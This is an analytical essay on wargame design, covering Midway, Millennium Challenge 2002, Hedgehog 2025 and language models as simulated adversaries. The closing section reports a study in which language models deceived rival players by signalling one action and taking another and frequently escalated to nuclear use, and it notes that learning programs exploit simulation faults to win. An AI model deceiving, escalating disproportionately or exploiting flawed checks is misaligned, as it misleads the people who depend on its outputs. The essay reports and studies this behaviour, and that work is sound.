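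*You Sank My Aircraft Carrier!* (2021), by Naval War College Museum curator Rob Doane, defends Ugaki in an episode that writers on wargaming often tell as a story about arrogance. The bombers in the game flew from land and attacked from high altitude. B-17s from Midway did the same in the battle, and according to Cox dropped more than 320 bombs on Japanese ships without a hit. Dive-bombers from American carriers did the fatal damage. Ugaki's judgment was more accurate than the dice roll on the narrow question of what high-altitude bombers could do to a moving ship.

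Doane also doubts the story itself, because it comes from Mitsuo Fuchida, a Japanese pilot who gave false accounts of other events in the war and whom Doane counts as the only witness. However, *More Midway and the Fixed Wargame Hypothesis* (2011), a post on a wargaming blog, points out that Fuchida wrote his book with a second witness, Masatake Okumiya, the umpire who threw the dice. Still, the two men produced a single account and may have wanted to shift blame for a failed plan onto Ugaki.

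It is fairer to judge Ugaki by whether he would have overruled an equally lucky throw that helped Japan. Fuchida and Okumiya wrote that the umpires' verdicts on air combat also changed, always in Japan's favour. If that is true, it is stronger evidence of bias than his ruling on the two carriers. Ugaki could have avoided suspicion by correcting the rule for high-altitude bombing before anyone threw the dice.

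The carrier ruling also had little to do with the most important belief, that the American fleet would not be waiting. During the games someone asked what would happen if American carriers ambushed Vice Admiral Chuichi Nagumo's carriers while his aircraft were attacking Midway. Nagumo's air officer, Minoru Genda, dismissed the danger with a boast. *More Midway and the Fixed Wargame Hypothesis* reproduces a passage in which Rubel argues that the planners avoided the question because their plan depended on surprise, and taking an ambush seriously would have meant admitting that they might not achieve it. He thinks they should at least have searched the sea north-east of Midway more thoroughly.

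In these first games the American fleet stayed in port, which apparently worried even Genda. The officer playing the Americans did what the Japanese expected Americans to do, so the games could not show that the expectation was wrong.

In Cox's more damning version, the Japanese officer playing the Americans did exactly what the American commander, Admiral Chester Nimitz, later did, and an umpire ruled it "impossible". The blog traces what seems to be the same story to an angry 1946 pamphlet by Masataka Chihaya, a former Japanese naval officer, who got it second-hand and named no source. Fuchida and Okumiya do not mention it, although it would have helped their case. It may have happened, but the evidence is too weak to settle the argument.

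The Japanese played again on 25 May, two days before the carriers sailed. This time the American carriers came out. Japan lost one carrier and had two damaged, while the Americans lost both of theirs. There is no sign that Ugaki changed the result. Steeljaw Scribe's *Countdown to Midway* adds that the final round exposed a gap in the planned air searches. Nagumo's staff assured Yamamoto that they could handle such an attack.

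According to the blog, the games did lead to one useful order, that Nagumo keep half of his torpedo bombers armed for use against ships. He disobeyed it in the battle when he began rearming his reserve aircraft for a second attack on Midway before he knew that American carriers were nearby, and they caught him before he could launch a strike against them. The games had therefore changed an order but not the belief behind the plan, and by 25 May the planners had almost no time to make larger changes.

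### Millennium Challenge 2002

In July and August 2002 the US Joint Forces Command ran Millennium Challenge, which combined computer simulation with live troops at bases across the United States. It cost about $250 million and involved more than 13,500 people. The scenario was set in the Persian Gulf in 2007. Blue was testing "rapid decisive operations", which meant studying an enemy's whole society in advance, predicting how the enemy would react, and defeating him quickly.

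Jones reports in *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes* that General William Kernan, who headed the command, had promised that Red would have free play and could win. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded Red. He gave his own account in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), a secret U.S. Department of Defense report that the department released in part in 2024.

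Blue had positioned ships in the Gulf and sent Red a list of demands that expired on 27 July. Van Riper assumed Blue would attack at the deadline and decided to strike first. He knew that Blue could intercept radio and telephone calls, so he sent his most sensitive orders by courier, and his control towers signalled to aircraft with flashing lights. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that his ships and aircraft carried out harmless-looking manoeuvres for several days to set a pattern. Egypt had lulled the Israelis in much the same way in 1973. Van Riper hid the signal to attack in the morning call to prayer.

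Blue had evidence of what was coming. In an assessment on 15 July, Blue noted that Red was practising how to make missiles from ships and aircraft reach an American ship almost simultaneously, but classed this as training. On 26 July Red flew a rehearsal over land with about two-thirds of the aircraft it planned to use, and Van Riper saw no reaction from Blue.

Blue also expected Red to communicate as an American force would. Its officers believed that if they destroyed parts of Red's network, Red would switch to mobile and satellite phones, which Blue could tap. But Blue's own database described Van Riper's couriers and long-serving subordinates who needed few orders. Even some of the staff controlling the exercise assumed the same as Blue's officers until someone briefed them in detail on how Van Riper worked.

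Red attacked with missiles from aircraft and commercial ships. Within ten minutes it had sunk 19 American ships, including an aircraft carrier. Van Riper told Jones that the headquarters went quiet with shock.

### Refloating the fleet

The control staff then reduced Blue's losses to four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. According to Van Riper's report, they set the losses by working backwards from the smallest fleet Blue needed to continue.

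Kernan explained the disaster differently at a September press briefing (U.S. Department of Defense, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned*, 2002). He said the live ships had to stay in narrow training lanes near the coast. The software moved the simulated fleet to match, which put it within sight of Red's shore instead of far over the horizon. Operators had also switched off some of the ships' simulated defences because they kept shooting at civilian traffic. The Navy complained that it would never fight that way.

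These are serious game artifacts. Van Riper's report deals with a third, that the software did not let Blue shoot down missiles launched from aircraft. A retired naval officer reassessed the battle without any hits from those missiles and found that Blue would have lost only one ship fewer, a cruiser. But he did not correct for the fleet's position or the defences that operators had switched off, so the figure of 19 ships is poor evidence of what such an attack would do to a real fleet.

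The exercise is better evidence about Blue's estimate, because the position of the ships does not explain why Blue's analysts classed preparations for a combined missile attack as training. The organisers could have refloated every ship and still told Blue's staff that they had misread the warnings.

They also had good reasons to refloat the ships. About a fifth of the forces involved were training with real equipment, and Kernan had transport aircraft for only 36 hours. If the fleet had stayed sunk, thousands of troops would have missed training that they could not easily reschedule.

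The restrictions that followed are harder to defend as part of a test. Van Riper's report gives the details.

| Date in 2002 | Restriction on Red |
|---|---|
| Before the start | Red could not attack Blue's forces as they deployed to the Gulf |
| 29 July | Red could not start a fight at night, although Blue could |
| From 29 July | The exercise director sent orders to Red's chief of staff, bypassing Van Riper |
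| 29 July | Red had to turn on air-defence radars so that Blue could attack them, and might have to switch off any that survived |
| From 29 July | Red could not use chemical weapons |
| 5 August | Red had to surrender two of four disputed islands, because Blue was too weak to take all four |
| 5 to 9 August | Staff supplied the Red commander's location each day, because Blue could not find him, until Blue's special forces killed him on schedule |

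Blue also fired 67 more anti-missile interceptors than the Navy was due to own. Van Riper gave up command partway through and stayed on as an adviser. He concluded that the organisers had scripted Blue's victory and that any claim to have tested the concepts was "not credible".

### An experiment or an exercise

Kernan denied that anyone had decided the result in advance. He thought Van Riper had mistaken an experiment for an exercise. General Peter Pace, the second most senior officer in the US military, made the same distinction, according to Nextgov (2002). In an exercise two teams play more freely against each other, whereas the organisers of an experiment can change things to see what happens. Kernan regretted using the phrase "free play".

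He had a point about some of the aims. He wanted to know, for instance, whether Blue's commander could plan a raid at short notice after receiving new intelligence, and he did not much care whether the raid succeeded. A scripted enemy is good enough for testing that, or for testing whether a general can talk to 400 planners from an aircraft.

But Blue was also supposed to be testing whether it could understand an enemy well enough to defeat him quickly, and it could not test that against an enemy who turned on his radars when told to. Kernan replied that in a real chemical attack Blue would have waited for the contamination to clear or landed elsewhere, and his timetable allowed neither. That justifies the ban on chemical weapons for the live landings, but it also means that the landings could not show how Blue would cope with an enemy who used them.

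Kernan's recommendations were more cautious than one might expect from Van Riper's criticism. He recommended only two of the four main concepts. He held back the other two, which depended most on understanding and predicting the enemy, saying they needed more work.

The U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* calls the event the "most extensive and realistic assessment" of its concepts so far. According to Jones, it describes the loss of the carrier group as only "moderately unsuccessful". But according to Zenko's *Millennium Challenge* (2015), the report also acknowledges that the limits on Red eventually produced a scripted ending that ensured Blue's victory. Zenko also reports that General B. B. Bell, who commanded Blue, called the sinking of his fleet a disaster from which everyone had learned. Some of Blue's officers may therefore have changed their minds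 about Red even though the official report played down the loss.

### Ukrainian drone crews in Estonia

More than 16,000 troops from 12 NATO countries took part in Hedgehog 2025, a live exercise in Estonia in May 2025. Live exercises fall outside Perla's definition of a wargame, but this one is relevant because soldiers with recent experience of a new kind of war played part of the enemy force.

The best-known account is Jillian Kay Melchior's February 2026 opinion article in The Wall Street Journal. In one scenario, a force of several thousand, including British and Estonian troops, tried to attack. A team of about ten Ukrainians counterattacked with drones and, in roughly half a day, made mock strikes that destroyed 17 armoured vehicles and hit about 30 other targets. A participant on the enemy side recalled that the NATO troops had walked around without camouflage and left their tents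 and vehicles in the open. Aivar Hanniotti, an Estonian who led an opposing unit of about 100 people, said his side had eliminated two battalions in a day.

These figures come largely from people who played the enemy or work with drones, and who want NATO to take drones more seriously. They may well be right, but a mock strike would not always destroy a vehicle in war, because jamming stops some drones and others miss or fail to explode. If only a third of the 47 strikes had worked, the team would still have hit about 16 targets, which is a lot for ten people.

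The cause is less certain than the result. The troops may have been following habits from before drones made it so hard to hide, which would be pattern fixation. They may also have been careless because they knew nobody would really bomb their tents. The organisers could have tested these explanations by asking the commanders beforehand how soon they expected Red to find them. If an officer expected to stay hidden for a day, he misjudged the enemy, which would suggest pattern fixation. If he expected Red to find him within an hour and still left the tents in the open, that would suggest carelessness.

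Arbo Probal, who headed the Estonian military's drone programme, said the organisers wanted to stress and overload units as quickly as possible. A one-sided result therefore does not mean the exercise went wrong. The British Army also used Hedgehog to test ASGARD, a network that links sensors to weapons, and presented that trial as a success. Both accounts can be true, because an army can improve its targeting and still be easy to find.

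NATO armies were already buying drones and studying the war in Ukraine before Hedgehog, so later purchases and training courses prove little about its influence. A rematch would be more informative. If the same battalions faced the same drone crews a year later and lost far fewer vehicles, they would have learned something.

### Designing a game that can prove Blue wrong

According to *Six Rules for Wargaming* (Anderson and Dilegge, 2015), teachers of wargaming have long used Millennium Challenge as an example of how not to design a game. Much wargaming advice comes from cases like this one and from practitioners' judgement. Experiments support a few of the design choices that matter for testing an estimate, but most of those experiments were done outside wargaming.

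| Design choice | What it guards against | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| Red chooses its own methods | Blue meets only the enemy it expects | Historical cases and practitioners' judgement |
| Red and Blue work in separate cells | Players use information they could not have in war | Practitioners' judgement |
| The umpire is independent of the sponsor | The umpire protects the sponsor's plan | Historical cases and practitioners' judgement |
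| Blue writes down its estimate before each move | Players misremember what they expected | Experiments on hindsight |
| The teams play repeatedly and Red changes its methods | One lucky or unusual game decides the result | Statistical reasoning |
| Reviewers compare the estimates with the record | Blue explains its defeat away | Experiments on debriefing in other kinds of work |

Ugaki had helped prepare the plan he was umpiring, and Joint Forces Command was judging its own concepts. To avoid such conflicts of interest, Professional Wargaming's *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (2017) recommends that sponsors play Red but never play Blue or act as umpires. This is shrewd because a sponsor who plays Red can win only by finding weaknesses in his own plan. The guide also recommends that an independent board review the whole game. But it advises designers to match the sponsor's preconceptions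 as far as possible, so that he will accept the findings, without letting those preconceptions drive the design. Designers may struggle to do both when the game needs to test those preconceptions.

Separating the cells can also hide information that players need. Van Riper's computers filtered out Blue's true positions, and he hid his plans even from the colleague playing his own government. Kernan complained that this isolation also kept Van Riper from knowing about the limits on live forces. An organiser can reduce the conflict between free play and live training by playing the free game first, entirely in simulation, and holding the live training afterwards. Kernan said he would prefer to test concepts in simulation, where players can stop, go back and try again.

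The practice of writing estimates down has better support, from Fischhoff's experiments on hindsight. Once officers know where Red attacked, they can check their memory against the written estimate. Outsiders can use it too. Blue's assessment of 15 July 2002 is useful today because somebody recorded it before the attack.

Repeating a wargame makes its findings less dependent on luck. If a plan would fail in 30% of games, a single game has a 70% chance of missing the weakness, but five independent games have only a 17% chance of all missing it. Rubel notes that most wargames take place only once, so their results deserve less confidence than those of repeated experiments. Players may therefore learn more about an estimate from simple games they can repeat many times, like RAID's two-hour battles against a free Red, than from one enormous exercise.

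Red should also change its methods between games, because that makes it possible to tell bias from slowness. Suppose Blue plays the river example, in which four reports point south, and also a version in which Red attacks in the north and four equally strong reports point north. The table shows the probability that three kinds of staff assign to a northern attack at the end of each game. All three start at 80%.

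| Staff | After four reports pointing north | After four reports pointing south |
|---|---|---|
| Follows Bayes' rule | 98% | 20% |
| Gives too little weight to every report | 86% | 72% |
| Gives too little weight only to contrary reports | 98% | 72% |

The second and third staffs look identical when Red attacks in the south. Only the northern games show that the second is slow and the third is biased. The RAID experiments did not separate slowness from bias, but a series of games with written estimates could. The designer would have to change the Red players as well as their methods, or Blue might learn one team's habits and form a new template.

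The review should then cover the estimates as well as the score. In 2013 Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli pooled 46 samples of people at work and in training and found that debriefing improved performance by about 25% on average. They did not study whether officers revised their view of an enemy, but such a review would have given Blue's staff in 2002 a chance to explain why they had read the missile preparations as training.

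### Language models as Red

Good Red players are scarce, so developers have begun to use language models in their place. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Microsoft's Copilot included simulated adversaries when the researchers asked it to suggest possible uses. The paper also cites earlier warnings that models escalate conflicts disproportionately.

To test a fixed estimate, a model mainly needs to invent something that Blue does not expect. *Strategic Doctrine Language Models (sdLM)* (2026) describes SANDKASTEN-I, a 30-billion-parameter model trained partly on transcripts of 2,847 wargames. Its developers report that its Red tactics adapt to Blue's actions, show 85% "historical realism" against known enemy doctrine and include realistic surprises in 12% of scenarios.

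Realism of this kind is useful for teaching a new officer how an enemy normally fights, but less so for testing whether an experienced officer can recognise something new. If Red surprises Blue in only 12% of games, a Blue player who always expects doctrine will be right in the other 88% and may come to trust the template more. A human Red would save his surprise for when Blue was surest of the template. The 12% figure also does not show whether the surprises were new ideas or old tricks from the transcripts.

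The scoring can favour doctrine too. *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (2026) tests several ways of generating Red's response to a fixed Blue plan in 50 scenarios, from air defence to the evacuation of civilians. One method picks responses partly for how well they fit doctrine. The evaluation also includes a simple battle calculation that adjusts each side's combat power for quality and "doctrinal alignment", so a plan can lose strength simply for being unorthodox. Van Riper's couriers and light signals might have scored badly because they were unorthodox, which is also why they worked. The researchers acknowledge the limits of these checks, but such a score is not a sound basis for judging a surprising Red plan.

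General-purpose models have played more deceptively. In February 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London published a study in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival states through 21 simulated nuclear crises. On each turn, a model predicted its opponent's move, then chose a public signal and an action. The two did not have to match, and the models sometimes deceived each other by signalling one thing and doing another. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in nearly every game. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) takes research of this kind as a sign that language models may become important in wargaming.

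Payne's models chose their actions from a fixed ladder of escalation, so they could surprise an opponent with their timing or by breaking their word, but could not devise a new way to fight. To test whether a model can do so, a designer could have a model and a human each play Red in the same scenario and let them propose any plan. Experienced officers would first write down what they expected, and umpires who did not know who had proposed each plan would judge whether it could work. The best Red would be whichever most often produced workable plans the officers had not foreseen.

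Software that learns by playing may be more inventive than software that learns by reading. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) describes DARPA's Gamebreaker programme, which began in 2020 and used AI to look for imbalances and exploitable rules in games. The aim was to discover strategies that human commanders would overlook. Such systems can play millions of simulated games and keep whatever strategies win, including any that appear in no manual.

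Programs that learn to play wargames will keep any tactic that wins because of a fault in the simulation. A program playing Red in Millennium Challenge could have learned to wait for the software to move Blue's fleet next to the shore. An umpire would have to work out which of its victories a real enemy could repeat.
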